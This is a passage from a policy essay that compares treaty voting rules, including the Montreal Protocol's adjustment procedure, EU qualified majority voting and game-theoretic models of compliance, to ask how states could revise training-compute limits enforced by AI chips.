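Raising the threshold is a weaker remedy. If two states each have exactly the blocking minority, they can pass a change alone when 2(n − k + 1) is at least k. With 100 votes, they can do this at any threshold up to 67. At 68, the blocking minority falls to 33, so two such states have 66 votes and need votes from a third state. But if each kept the 34 votes that formed a blocking minority at 67, they could still pass a change alone.

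An agreement can also require separate majorities in groups with opposed interests. Some commodity agreements gave exporting countries half the votes and importing countries the other half, and the Montreal Protocol requires majorities among both developing and developed countries. An AI agreement could group the states that make advanced chips separately from those that buy them. If the first group had only two members, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto.

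### Majority rule as a check on the leader

Aarne and Petrie's case for letting a majority restrain an overly powerful state depends on the states being unsure which of them would be restrained. To see how unsure they must be, suppose that restraining that state (the leader) gives each other state a benefit of B and the leader a loss of L. A state that puts its own chance of being the leader at r expects to gain from the rule if (1 − r) × B is greater than r × L, that is, if r is below B/(B + L). If L equals B, every state with less than an even chance of being the leader should accept the rule. If L is three times B, the limit is 25%.

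Five states with equal prospects would each put r at 20%, so they would accept the rule if L was less than four times B. But if only the United States and China could plausibly become the leader, each might put its chance near 50%, and would accept only if it would lose less from being restrained than from the other's dominance. Japan, Germany or India would accept much more readily, since none of them expects to be the state that needs restraining.

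The calculation leaves out the possibility that the majority would restrain a state for political reasons. That possibility makes the rule less attractive to any state with many rivals. The calculation also suggests that the rule is easiest to agree on before any state has a clear lead, and that a state that pulls ahead will come to regret agreeing to it and may start building chips without the device.

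### Two dominant powers and many small states

An AI agreement might give two powers 40 votes each and twenty other states one vote each. If the threshold is 67 votes, each power has a veto, and the two together can pass any amendment.

If a change must also have a majority of the 22 states, the powers need at least ten of the small states to join them, and any eleven small states can block a change. If the twenty small states judged each proposal independently, the chance that ten or more would support an unwarranted change would be about 0.3%. But they would be far from independent, because most would buy their chips from one of the two powers and several might depend on it for their defence. The powers could also bring friendly states into the agreement to secure a majority. The Soviet Union did something similar in 1945, when it obtained separate United Nations seats for two of its own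 republics, Ukraine and Byelorussia.

Counting states stops the United States and China from imposing a change, but each can still block one. The EU avoids this second problem by requiring at least four states to block a decision. If an AI agreement required at least three, the United States and China could not block a change even by acting together, so they would presumably refuse to join.

The powers might tolerate a rule that at least two states are needed to block a change, since each power could still block one with a single ally. The EU has a comparable rule for votes in which only some members take part: a blocking minority needs enough states to represent more than 35% of the participating states' population, plus one more state.

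A chip cannot count refusals, so engineers would have to write the minimum number of refusals needed to block a change as an alternative way for the change to pass. With shares of 34, 34, 12, 10 and 10, the chip could accept either 67 votes from at least three signers or any four signatures, whatever their weight. On the earlier assumptions, a warranted change would pass with probability 0.80 and an unwarranted one with probability 0.022. Compared with the same rule without the alternative, warranted changes would be much more likely to pass and unwarranted ones only slightly more likely.

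The four-signature route would also act as a release clause if one power secretly freed its own chips. As before, the drawback is that four states could use it against a fifth that had complied. The rule would help least where a power has a dependable ally, and both the United States and China could probably find one.

### Blocs that vote as one

With the original shares of 35, 30, 15, 10 and 10, suppose that C, D and E agree always to vote together. Their bloc has 35 votes. A and the bloc together have 70 votes and can pass a change. A and B have only 65, as do B and the bloc, so neither pair can. Every change now needs both A and the bloc, so B, previously the second most influential state, has no influence even though it still has 30 votes. The parties should therefore test proposed weights against the alliances that are likely to form.

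A change in weights can also weaken a bloc. From 1957 until 2014, each EU state had an assigned number of votes, according to Destatis' *New method of calculating a qualified majority*. Transport & Environment's *New Council voting means Germany not just Europe's reluctant paymaster* calculated that Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia together had 63% of the votes needed to block a proposal under the old system (58 of 92), but 36% of the population needed under the new one (64 million of 179 million).

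The EU would be a difficult bloc for an AI agreement. If its 27 members counted separately, they could supply a majority of states in any agreement with up to 53 parties. If the EU counted as one party, France and Germany would share a signature with the 25 other members.

Aarne and Petrie mention dividing each state's votes among several independent representatives. If a state's representatives could disagree, its blocking share would not always act as a veto. But Aarne and Petrie expect governments to force their representatives to vote together, which seems likely on any question that affects national security.

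Poland lobbied for protection against its loss of voting weight, and in 2007 obtained a right to delay decisions. States that fall short of a blocking minority can demand more negotiation if they represent at least 55% of the population needed to block. EU Monitor's *European Council decides by qualified majority* describes the same 55% test for decisions by heads of government. A simple majority can end the delay, according to Transport & Environment.

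An AI agreement could adopt something similar. In the 100-vote example, 55% of the blocking minority of 34 is about 19 votes, which D and E could supply together. The chip could immediately install a change that has at least 82 votes, since no more than 18 would be missing, and wait 60 days to install one that has 67 to 81. The outvoted states would have time to negotiate or to prepare their developers for the new limit. The delay could be dangerous if the change was a response to alarming test results, and a state planning to cheat could use it to train the model that the new limit was meant to prevent.

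## The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure

Under the Montreal Protocol, a qualified majority of the parties can tighten a numerical limit for every party, and no parliament has to ratify the change. The treaty, signed in 1987, phases out industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that filters out harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. The Protocol took effect in January 1989 and has 198 parties, including nearly every state.

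Each chemical on the treaty's lists has an ozone-depleting potential, which is how much ozone a tonne of it destroys compared with a tonne of a standard CFC. A party multiplies its tonnes of each chemical by that figure and adds up the results for each group of chemicals. The total may not exceed a set percentage of the party's total in a baseline year. From January 1994, for instance, developed countries could use no more than 25% of the CFCs they had used in 1986.

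### The steps in Article 2

The parties can change these percentages and dates by a procedure called adjustment, which Article 2, paragraph 9 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets out as follows.

1. Panels of experts assess the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its cost. They do this every four years, and any adjustment must rest on their assessments.
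2. A party proposes an adjustment, and the treaty's secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. At the meeting, the parties "make every effort to reach agreement by consensus".
4. If that fails, they can vote "as a last resort". The adjustment needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting. It also needs a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting.
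5. The depositary, the official who keeps the treaty's records, notifies all parties. The decision binds every one of them.
6. The adjustment takes effect six months after that notice, unless the decision sets another date.

Under the Protocol's text, an outvoted party has no right to opt out of an adjustment. It can leave the Protocol with a year's notice, but then faces the trade bans that apply to non-parties.

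Because of the two six-month periods, an adjustment takes at least a year from proposal to effect. The parties normally meet once a year, so evidence that arrives five months before a meeting comes too late for a proposal at that meeting. The proposal would wait 17 months for the following meeting, and the change would take effect 23 months after the evidence arrived.

### Changes that need an amendment

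An adjustment can change the "scope, amount and timing" of the controls on chemicals already on the lists. To control a new chemical, the parties must amend the Protocol under the rules of its parent treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985. If consensus fails, two-thirds of those voting can adopt an amendment, but it binds only the states that ratify it.

The original text was less clear about this. It said that a decision to add a chemical would take effect once two-thirds of the parties voting had accepted it. The parties deleted that sentence in the 1990 London Amendment, whose text the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published as *Annex II* (1990).

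The distinction protects states less than it may seem to. In 1987 the parties agreed only to halve their CFC use by the late 1990s. In 1990 they used an adjustment to change this to a complete phase-out by 2000. A government that had accepted the smaller cut was then bound by the larger one without its parliament having a further say. States that join such a treaty therefore accept that others may decide how far the controls on a listed chemical will go, as well as how fast.

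### Whether adjustments can loosen

The Protocol allows "further adjustments and reductions of production or consumption". Because the phrase lists adjustments separately from reductions, an adjustment could presumably be an increase. But the word "further" and the preamble, which names the elimination of ozone-depleting chemicals as the ultimate objective, suggest that the drafters intended adjustments to tighten the limits. Adjustments must be based on expert assessments, but this would not prevent an increase if the experts found a chemical less harmful than they had thought.

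In 1995, the parties lowered the ozone-depleting potential of methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6. This did not let anyone use more of it, because methyl bromide is in a group by itself and the new figure shrank each party's baseline and current total in the same proportion. If a party had used 1,000 tonnes in the baseline year, a 25% cut would leave it 750 tonnes under either figure. In a group of several chemicals, a lower figure for one would free some of the allowance for the others. The parties to a training limit would have to decide how many 8-bit operations count as one 32-bit operation, and they could similarly loosen or tighten the limit by changing that ratio without changing the headline number.

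The clearest case of loosening is the most recent adjustment, which the parties adopted in Quito in 2018. It covered hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), weaker ozone-depleting chemicals that replaced many CFCs. The existing rules let developed countries use 0.5% of their baseline amount in the 2020s, but only to service existing refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment. The adjustment let them also use it for existing fire-protection equipment, solvents in rocket engine manufacture and certain burn treatments, without raising the total allowance. No adjustment appears to have raised an overall limit.

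The parties have usually dealt with hardship through exemptions. The schedules for CFCs and several other chemicals let the parties permit continued production for uses they agree are essential, and the methyl bromide schedule has a similar clause for critical uses. The parties grant these exemptions through ordinary decisions, which a United States court has declined to treat as binding law. The Protocol lets any party adopt stricter limits than the common schedule without the others' agreement.

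### The change of voting rule in 1990

The 1987 Protocol required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The London Amendment replaced this condition with a requirement for separate majorities of developing countries and of other parties.

The old condition favoured rich countries, which then used most of the world's CFCs. The United States and Western European countries could together block any adjustment, while developing countries could do so only if they made up more than a third of the votes. But the treaty needed developing countries such as China and India, which had not joined. As their people bought refrigerators, growing CFC use there could have cancelled out much of the reduction elsewhere.

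The negotiators did not state a reason for the new voting rule in the London Amendment, but the rest of the package suggests that they wanted to encourage developing countries to join. The amendment also set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the agreed extra costs that developing countries incur in complying. It kept a ten-year delay for developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person. The separate majority gave developing countries a collective veto, and the Fund's Executive Committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from richer ones. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

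Rich countries had their own reason to give up the consumption test, whether or not their negotiators thought of it. They would lose weight under it if they phased chemicals out first. Suppose they use 85 units of a chemical and developing countries use 15. At first, the rich countries can block any adjustment. Once they have phased the chemical out, developing countries account for all remaining use and can block any adjustment, while the rich countries have no weight under the test. Similarly, if an AI agreement weighted votes by installed compute, the states that cut their compute the most would lose the most votes.

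About three-quarters of the 198 parties are developing countries, so they could supply a two-thirds majority on their own. The present rule prevents them from adopting an adjustment alone by also requiring a separate majority of the other parties. That group has about fifty members, 27 of them EU member states. If the EU states vote together, they can block any adjustment or supply the group's majority on their own. The United States can't do either alone. To block an adjustment, it would need about two dozen allies in its group or about a third of all the parties.

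The Protocol is therefore a rare case of a great power accepting binding numerical limits that other parties could tighten over its objection. But the limits concern refrigerants and solvents, and it remains untested whether the United States would obey an adjustment it had voted against.

### The record of adjustments

The parties have adopted adjustments at seven meetings. The table leaves out minor changes, and its dates apply to developed countries unless otherwise noted. Halons are firefighting chemicals, and carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform are mainly solvents.

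| Meeting | Earlier schedule | Schedule after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Halve CFC use by the late 1990s; freeze halon use | End both in 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride in 2000, methyl chloroform in 2005 | End halons in 1994, the others in 1996 |
| Vienna, 1995 | Freeze methyl bromide at its 1991 level | End it in 2010 |
| Montreal, 1997 | End methyl bromide in 2010 | End it in 2005, and in 2015 in developing countries |
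| Beijing, 1999 | Let developed countries go on making some CFCs and halons for developing countries | End this production in 2010 |
| Montreal, 2007 | End HCFCs in developing countries in 2040 | End them in 2030, with a small allowance for repairs until 2040 |
| Quito, 2018 | Limit the last HCFC allowance to servicing cooling equipment | Allow a few more uses |

The Copenhagen adjustment, adopted on 25 November 1992, imposed the sharpest change. Thirteen months later, developed countries had to stop producing new halons and cut CFCs to a quarter of their 1986 level. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), in a version that includes the changes up to 1999, shows that the adjustment also brought forward the end of methyl chloroform by nine years, only two years after the London Amendment first controlled the chemical. But the United States and the European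 Community had already announced earlier phase-outs of their own, so the adjustment partly extended to everyone a policy the largest producers had chosen for themselves.

The parties revised the limit on methyl bromide as the evidence and the alternatives developed. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* gives the text of the 1990s changes. In 1995 the parties planned cuts of 25% in 2001, 50% in 2005 and 100% in 2010. Less than two years later they replaced this schedule with cuts of 25% in 1999, 50% in 2001, 70% in 2003 and 100% in 2005. The first new cut applied fifteen months after the parties agreed to it.

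The six-month period before adjustments take legal effect starts only when the depositary sends the notice, so all seven sets took effect about seven to ten months after adoption. The parties have never voted on an adjustment. In July 2026 the head of the treaty's secretariat said that a vote on the membership of a committee "would be a first under the Montreal Protocol", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

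The parties have not adopted an adjustment since the one in Quito. In July 2025 a working group of the parties considered the allowance for repairs in developing countries, which averages 2.5% of their baseline a year from 2030 to 2040. It agreed to keep the figure and saw no need for a formal decision. The working group sent no new adjustment to the parties' November 2026 meeting in Kigali. The remaining schedules already lead to zero for most ozone-depleting chemicals, so there may be little left to adjust until the parties turn to the chemicals that replaced them.

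### The Kigali Amendment

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs and HCFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. They do not harm the ozone layer, but many warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. HFCs were not on the Protocol's lists, so the parties needed an amendment to control them.

Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controls on HFCs in 2009, according to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026). For six years other parties objected even to forming a group to negotiate an amendment. They dropped their objections at a meeting in Dubai in 2015, by which time four proposals were under consideration, according to PHCPPros' *World could agree to HFC phase down in 2016* (2015). The parties adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016, and it entered into force on 1 January 2019.

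The Kigali Amendment entered into force fairly quickly after its adoption because it needed only twenty ratifications. The four earlier amendments, adopted between 1990 and 1999, each took about 19 to 27 months. But an amendment in force binds only the states that have ratified it. In November 2026, ten years after the Kigali Amendment's adoption, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The other 22 included Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Qatar.

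Some of these states may not oppose the controls. At the November 2025 meeting, Yemen said it was willing to ratify but could not because of a coup d'état, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). An adjustment would have bound Yemen without any domestic action. States may also have less incentive to ratify now, because the Protocol's ban on trading HFCs with states that have not accepted the controls starts only in 2033.

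Amendments also take continuing diplomatic effort. UNEP lists decisions on the status of ratification at nearly every annual meeting from 1991 onwards. Those covering the four earlier amendments continued until 2014, fifteen years after the parties adopted the last of them. All 197 states and organisations that were then parties eventually ratified all four.

An adjustment binds every party within a year of adoption, whereas an amendment may take a decade or more to bind the last of them. This difference is a fairer measure of the time saved by skipping ratification than the seven years between the first HFC proposal and adoption. Most of those years went on persuading states to negotiate at all, and skipping ratification would not have removed their objections. HFCs also raised the new question of whether a treaty about ozone should regulate gases that affect only the climate.

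Now that the protocol lists HFCs, the parties can tighten the schedules for cutting them by adjustment. India, which ratified in 2021, has to freeze its HFC use in 2028 and cut it by 85% by 2047. A future adjustment could bring those dates forward without a new ratification, which gives hesitant states one more reason to stay out.

### Why the parties have tightened so often

The parties have eliminated nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty controls. Several features of the treaty could explain why they kept agreeing to stricter limits, and most have little to do with the voting rule.

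Substitutes are probably the most important factor. Once chemical companies could sell alternatives to CFCs, a ban cost their customers much less and could even benefit the companies. The treaty may have helped produce those alternatives. Durwood Zaelke, who heads an institute that campaigns for fast action on climate change, argues in Mint's *Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026) that binding schedules gave manufacturers a reason to invest in substitutes, because they could see when the market for the old chemicals would shrink.

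The exceptions support this explanation. All these chemicals come under the same treaty, panels and Fund, yet the parties have treated them very differently. Nitrous oxide, which comes largely from farming, is the last significant ozone-depleting substance that the Protocol does not control. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed only an assessment of it, but withdrew the proposal because the African states needed to consult further. Several other states argued against any new commitment, partly because many developing countries depend on agriculture. Methyl bromide is exempt when exporters use it to kill pests in cargo, and its concentration in the atmosphere has stopped falling. Experts told the parties that current aircraft designs will depend on one of the halons for at least fifty years, although stocks may run out around 2035. The parties ended halon production anyway, relying on existing stocks.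 They have therefore accepted some cuts without a perfect substitute, but they seem to have considered cost when choosing their targets.

The Multilateral Fund lowered the cost further for developing countries. The London Amendment states that their ability to comply will depend on receiving money and technology. If a developing country cannot meet its obligations because the help was inadequate, it can notify the secretariat, and the other parties may not open non-compliance proceedings against it until a meeting of the parties has considered the case. This gives a developing country that loses a vote some protection against having to pay for the result.

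The parties must reach a new agreement on the Fund every three years, which gives both sides something to bargain with. For 2027 to 2029, the expert panel first estimated that developing countries would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion. Donors asked for figures closer to actual consumption, while recipients wanted the panel to include more kinds of cost. In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The previous figure was a record $965 million. If funding falls well short of need, developing countries may become less willing to accept new adjustments.

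The trade measures explain why states joined and stayed in the Protocol better than they explain why members agreed to faster phase-outs. Parties had to ban imports of the original chemicals from non-parties starting in January 1990, and exports to them starting in January 1993. A state counts as a non-party for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted. A country that relied on imported CFCs therefore could not escape a tighter schedule by staying out, because its supply would stop altogether. In November 2025 the parties used a related sanction for the first time when they suspended all HCFC trade with North Korea, which had repeatedly exceeded its limits.

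The assessment panels gave governments a common set of facts to argue from. The panel on technology and economics has 19 members, draws on more than 150 volunteer experts, and describes itself as policy neutral. Panels like this can tell the parties whether an earlier date is feasible. Without them, each government might rely on its own industry for the answer. Governments can still disagree, as they did over the Fund. The panels also have a growing workload and difficulty recruiting.

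The possibility of a vote may also have encouraged agreement. A state that expects to lose a vote has a reason to bargain beforehand for a longer timetable or an exemption, much as Russia did over the Novichok listing under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Direct evidence for this is hard to find, because when the threat of a vote works, no vote is held. HFCs offer some indirect evidence. The parties could have outvoted opponents of an HFC amendment, but the opponents could then have declined to ratify it, so the threat was weak and the deadlock lasted for years.

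The dispute over a committee seat shows how reluctant the parties are to vote. In November 2025 Czechia put itself forward for the Eastern European seat on the committee that reviews compliance. Russia objected that the regional group had not nominated it. Twenty-four states spoke in support of Czechia, but the parties postponed the decision until after midnight and then left it to a special meeting the following July, where they gave the seat to Azerbaijan by acclamation. One state had kept the seat open for eight months, though the rules allowed a vote. This was a minor matter, and the parties might act differently if the ozone layer depended on it, but a majority rule does little to make an agreement easier to revise if the parties are unwilling to use it.

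These explanations all predict the same outcome and there is only one Montreal Protocol, so we can't tell from the record how much each contributed. The voting rule probably mattered less than the low cost of complying. The rule that adjustments bind all parties without ratification did make a visible difference, because it turned each agreement into an obligation within months.

### What carries over to on-chip policies

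A training limit resembles the Protocol's controls. It is a number that the parties could revise without rewriting the rest of the agreement, and it would depend on conversion factors that experts can update. The evidence behind it would also change quickly, as ozone science did in the years when the parties made their largest adjustments.

Some of the protocol's supporting measures could also have counterparts in an AI agreement. Chip-producing states could refuse to sell advanced chips to countries outside the agreement. This sanction could be stronger than the trade bans on CFCs, since far fewer countries can make advanced chips than could make CFCs. Rich countries could offer poorer ones access to AI services in return for accepting a limit that the poorer countries did nothing to make necessary. An expert panel could report on what models trained with a given amount of compute can do,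 although many of the people who know this best work for a few companies that may not want to share the information.

The Protocol's timetable is too slow for AI. If better training methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year, a compute limit revised twelve months after the evidence arrived would by then allow models that would have needed three times the intended compute with the old methods. If the evidence missed a meeting, the delay would be 23 months and the factor about eight. Most of the Protocol's delay comes from its notice periods, which an AI agreement could shorten. But those periods also give outvoted states time to prepare, and the more a change burdens them, the more they will want that time.

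The Protocol's 1987 preamble had also already named elimination as the objective, so an adjustment mostly settled how soon the parties would reach it. The parties to a training limit, however, might disagree about whether it should eventually fall, stay the same or disappear. An outvoted state would then have lost an argument about the purpose of the agreement, which would be harder to accept than a shorter deadline.

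The military stakes differ even more. A country that stopped using CFCs a few years earlier than it wanted paid more for refrigeration, but its rivals gained no power over it. A state that has to stop training larger AI models may fall behind in intelligence analysis or cyber operations, and a rival that evades the limit could become dangerous. North Korea's excess HCFCs damaged the ozone layer slightly and threatened nobody's security, so the other parties could wait years before imposing a trade ban. The Quito exemption for rocket engines suggests that even a small effect on a strategic industry can lead the parties to make an exception.

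The Protocol's voting rule is harder to copy for AI because frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China. The Protocol can spread its votes over 198 parties because nearly all of them used the chemicals, and no state outside the EU can dominate either voting group. If an AI agreement put the United States and China in a group of two, each would have a veto. If it put them in a larger group, other states could outvote both on a technology in which the two countries lead.

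The Protocol also leaves each government to carry out an adjustment through its own laws and import licences, which gives a state that falls behind some room. At the November 2025 meeting, the parties considered a plan by Saint Vincent and the Grenadines to return to compliance with its HFC limits by 2035. They asked for a revised plan and warned of further measures, but imposed no penalty. They also approved changes to the baseline figures of eleven countries. An outvoted government could similarly pass the necessary laws late, or explain that it needed more time, and probably remain in reasonable standing. But chips that had installed a lower training limit would block the next run above it, whatever the government's reasons for delay.

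## Whether stronger enforcement favours vetoes or majorities

A government that can carry out a decision late or badly has less to fear from losing a vote. Chips that apply a new training limit as soon as they install it would remove that leeway, and two well-known arguments lead to opposite conclusions about how this should affect the voting rule. The economists Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, attribute unanimity to the lack of anyone who can make outvoted states comply. If they are right, enforcement by chips should make majority voting more attractive. By contrast, the legal scholar Weiler (1991), in *The Transformation of Europe*, argued that as the law of the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, became harder to evade, its member governments insisted on a veto over new laws.

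### Voting when nobody can force compliance

In Maggi and Morelli's model (*American Economic Review*, 2006), a group of states repeatedly decides whether to take a joint action that works only if every member takes part. In a customs union, for example, importers can avoid a higher common tariff by going through one member that refuses to raise it. A training limit is similar, because if one leading developer ignores it, the others get little protection.

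If the action works, each member gains B. A member that takes part loses L if it favours the action and H if it opposes the action, where L < B < H. As in Buchanan and Tullock's theory, members choose the voting rule before they know which side they will be on in future votes.

If some outside power could make every member comply, the best rule would be to act whenever the total benefit exceeds the total cost. This happens when at least q* of the N members are in favour, where

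q* = N × (H − B) / (H − L), rounded up to a whole number.

Suppose there are five states and the action gives each a benefit of 1, but taking part reduces a supporter's payoff by 0.5 and an opponent's by 1.5. Each supporter then gains 0.5 overall and each opponent loses 0.5. The formula gives 2.5, which rounds up to 3, so the best rule is 3-of-5.

Without enforcement, an outvoted state can save 0.5 by refusing to take part. It will comply only if it expects to lose more than that later, when the other members respond by ending their cooperation or expelling it. The condition is

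H − B ≤ U(q) × δ / (1 − δ),

where U(q) is a member's average gain per decision when q votes are enough, and δ is the discount factor, meaning how much a state values a gain at the next decision compared with the same gain now.

If each state supports a proposal with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the average gain is 0.31 under 3-of-5, 0.29 under 4-of-5 and 0.16 under unanimity. An outvoted state will comply under 3-of-5 if δ is at least 0.62. If δ is lower, unanimity is the only one of the three rules that works, because it never requires a state to act against its own interests.

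A 4-of-5 rule would not help impatient states, because it needs a slightly higher δ, 0.64. An outvoted state still saves 0.5 by refusing, and the cooperation it puts at risk is worth a little less. Maggi and Morelli prove in general that the best rule is either q* or unanimity, never a threshold in between. Real organisations do use such thresholds, however, including the IMF's 85%, so the model probably leaves out something important, such as differences in power between members.

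If chips forced every state to comply, a 3-of-5 majority would be the best rule however impatient the states were. Impatient states would gain 0.31 per decision instead of 0.16. On this argument, the parties to a hardware-enforced agreement would lose much of its value if they kept unanimity.

The argument depends on the enforcement device working, because a state that found a way round it would be in the same position as if there were no enforcement. Petrie and Aarne doubt whether existing enclosures could withstand state-backed attackers, and their doubts also give reason to doubt majority rule. The discount factor δ also reflects the chance that a state will still be taking part at the next decision. A government that expects the AI race to produce a permanent winner within a few years has little future cooperation to lose, so its δ would be low.

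### Which groups can sustain majority voting

In an extension of their model, Maggi and Morelli find that members who usually agree can more easily sustain majority voting as well as unanimity. Membership is worth more to them, so an outvoted member has more to lose by refusing to comply. In the five-state example, the δ needed for 3-of-5 falls from 0.62 towards 0.56 as the states' views come to coincide almost completely. States as far apart as the United States and China would need more patience, or better enforcement, than a group of allies to sustain majority voting.

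An opponent gains more from refusing to comply when it cares deeply about the issue, so the best arrangement for moderately patient states is unanimity on sensitive issues and a majority on technical ones. The European Union has roughly this arrangement. Judging by the model, this may partly reflect what states would be willing to obey.

Paying outvoted members makes majority voting possible among somewhat less patient states. The payments have to come after the outvoted member complies, since otherwise it could take the money and still refuse. But the majority can also refuse to pay, and a state that supports a proposal may vote against it in the hope of compensation. If states are impatient enough (δ is low), unanimity is still the best rule available to them.

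### European law and the veto

Weiler borrows two terms from the economist Albert Hirschman. Exit is leaving an organisation that performs badly, and voice is trying to change it from within. Weiler adds selective exit, in which a state remains a member but ignores the obligations it dislikes. He argues that when exit becomes harder, members demand more voice.

In the Community's early years, the European Commission could sue a member state for breaking Community law, but the case ended in a declaration without a penalty. The European Court of Justice strengthened enforcement by ruling in 1963 that individuals could rely on clear Community rules in their own national courts, and in 1964 that those rules override national law. A national judge could ask the Court how to interpret a rule and then decide the case, and a government would find it much harder to disobey its own judges than a court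 in Luxembourg.

In 1965 France objected to the start of majority voting scheduled in the European Community's founding treaty, and boycotted meetings of the Community's Council for several months. The settlement, the Luxembourg Accord, in practice allowed any government to veto proposed legislation. Weiler links this veto to the difficulty of evading Community law, and suggests that the harder a law is to evade, the less willing states are to give up control over making it. He sees the same pattern in the United Nations. The General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority, but they are generally not binding, whereas the Security Council can bind states and its permanent members have vetoes.

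His documentary evidence is modest. A British government report of 1975 said that Community law applied directly in member countries, and immediately added that each government could block decisions that threatened its important interests. A standard legal encyclopaedia calls the veto a significant factor in the decisions of Denmark, Britain and Greece to join. Both sources suggest that governments valued the veto once they had it, but neither shows that the Court's judgments led France to demand it.

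Weiler concedes that it is "difficult to adduce hard proof" and does not claim that the judgments provoked the French boycott. The law professor Schermers noted in a comment on the article that Weiler also gives weight to President de Gaulle's influence and to a decline in governments' political will. De Gaulle opposed giving power to supranational bodies in any case, and the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik has argued that French farming interests explain much of his European policy. The timing also fits Weiler's argument poorly. France's highest administrative court did not accept that Community law overrode later French statutes until 1989, so in 1965 the French government could still hope to evade that law at home.

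Weiler argues more convincingly that governments tolerated the Court's rulings because they controlled the making of new law. The veto also made them more willing to expand the Community's powers. From 1973 they made wide use of a treaty clause that let them act in new fields by unanimous agreement, extending the Community's work to consumer protection, the environment and research. States with a veto over on-chip policies might similarly be willing to let the chips enforce more kinds of rules.

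But the veto made the rules hard to revise. If the governments agreed on a limit for lead in petrol, none could later set a stricter one at home without the consent of all the others. Weiler thinks this made governments wary of agreeing to common standards. The problem grew as the Community expanded from six members to twelve.

The Single European Act then brought majority voting into use for most rules on the single market, although Community law was as hard to evade as before. This is the strongest historical evidence against treating Weiler's pattern as a law, because it shows that states can accept majority rule over obligations they cannot easily escape.

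The governments that accepted majority voting in the Single European Act had some reassurance. An outvoted government could apply to keep stricter national rules, under the supervision of the Commission and the Court. British and French ministers told their parliaments that the Luxembourg Accord still stood, and Margaret Thatcher called the act a "modest step forward". Weiler thinks these safeguards turned out to matter little, so the governments had given up more than they realised. The United States and China would probably examine a signature rule for their chips more suspiciously.

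### Comparisons across organisations

A single case cannot show whether enforcement generally leads states to demand vetoes. Maggi and Morelli observe that organisations sometimes move from unanimity to majority voting but hardly ever move back. In their model, this happens because an organisation can only become more valuable to its members as more states become available to join, since members can always turn applicants away. Outvoted members therefore become more willing to comply. The European Community after 1965 is a near-exception, because its governments used vetoes even though its treaty provided for majority voting.

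There is more statistical evidence on how much organisations decide than on why they use a given rule. *Decision-Making in International Organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 organisations between 1980 and 2011, measuring performance by the yearly growth in each one's policy output. Organisations that relied more on majority voting tended to perform better, though part of the effect depended on other features, such as how much access non-governmental groups had.

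This fits the calculations for independent approvers, in which a lower threshold lets more changes pass. But output is a poor measure of revisability, since it counts bad decisions along with good ones. The direction of causation is also unclear. In Maggi and Morelli's model, states choose majority voting in organisations whose members mostly agree and that make decisions often. Such organisations would probably produce more decisions under any rule.

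Blake and Payton's *Balancing Design Objectives* (2015) treats states' choice of voting rules for international organisations as a compromise between competing aims. If that is right, states adopt majority voting where they expect to be able to accept the results. Posner and Sykes's *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (2014) surveys the main systems and finds all of them unsatisfactory in some way. Neither study could test enforcement by chips, and few of the organisations they cover can force a member to do anything.

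### What a state expects from future votes

Maggi and Morelli ask which rule would be best for a state that does not know how its interests will compare with other states' interests. Weiler describes what governments demanded when they knew their interests fairly well and could hold up the Community's work. The five-state example shows how both accounts could be right.

Suppose that four states each support a proposal with probability 0.8, as before, but the fifth state's probability may be higher or lower. The gains and losses are unchanged, and the first four states always comply. The fifth state can sometimes evade a decision it opposed, without being punished or spoiling the result for the others. The table shows the share of proposals the fifth state must expect to support to prefer 3-of-5 to unanimity, and to prefer 3-of-5 to no agreement.

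| Chance of evading an unwelcome decision | Prefers 3-of-5 to unanimity | Prefers 3-of-5 to no agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Any share | Any share |
| 50% | Above 42% | Above 30% |
| 0% | Above 59% | Above 46% |

A state that expects to support half of all proposals would choose majority voting if it could evade half of the decisions it opposed, but unanimity if chips enforced every decision. Weiler describes this reaction to stronger enforcement. A state that expects to support 80% of proposals would prefer a 3-of-5 majority even with complete enforcement, as Maggi and Morelli's result implies.

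Stronger enforcement makes a majority rule more effective, but less acceptable to any state that expects to be outvoted often. Smaller states with little frontier AI development might expect to support most proposals to tighten a training limit, so they would have reason to favour a majority rule. The leading states would not have that reason, at least if they expected the others to vote for limits that removed their lead.

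Maggi and Morelli consider unequal members only briefly, in their closing remarks. They suggest that a state with less to lose from the organisation's collapse is harder to punish, so the best rule may sometimes give vetoes only to the more powerful members. Chips would weaken this argument only if they could hold powerful states to the agreement as firmly as weak ones.

### Leaving an agreement that chips enforce

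The 1946 whaling convention shows how far majority voting can go when states are free to opt out. Three-quarters of the votes cast are enough to change its catch limits. A government then has 90 days to object, and if one does, the others get at least another 90 days to object too. The change binds every government that has not objected.

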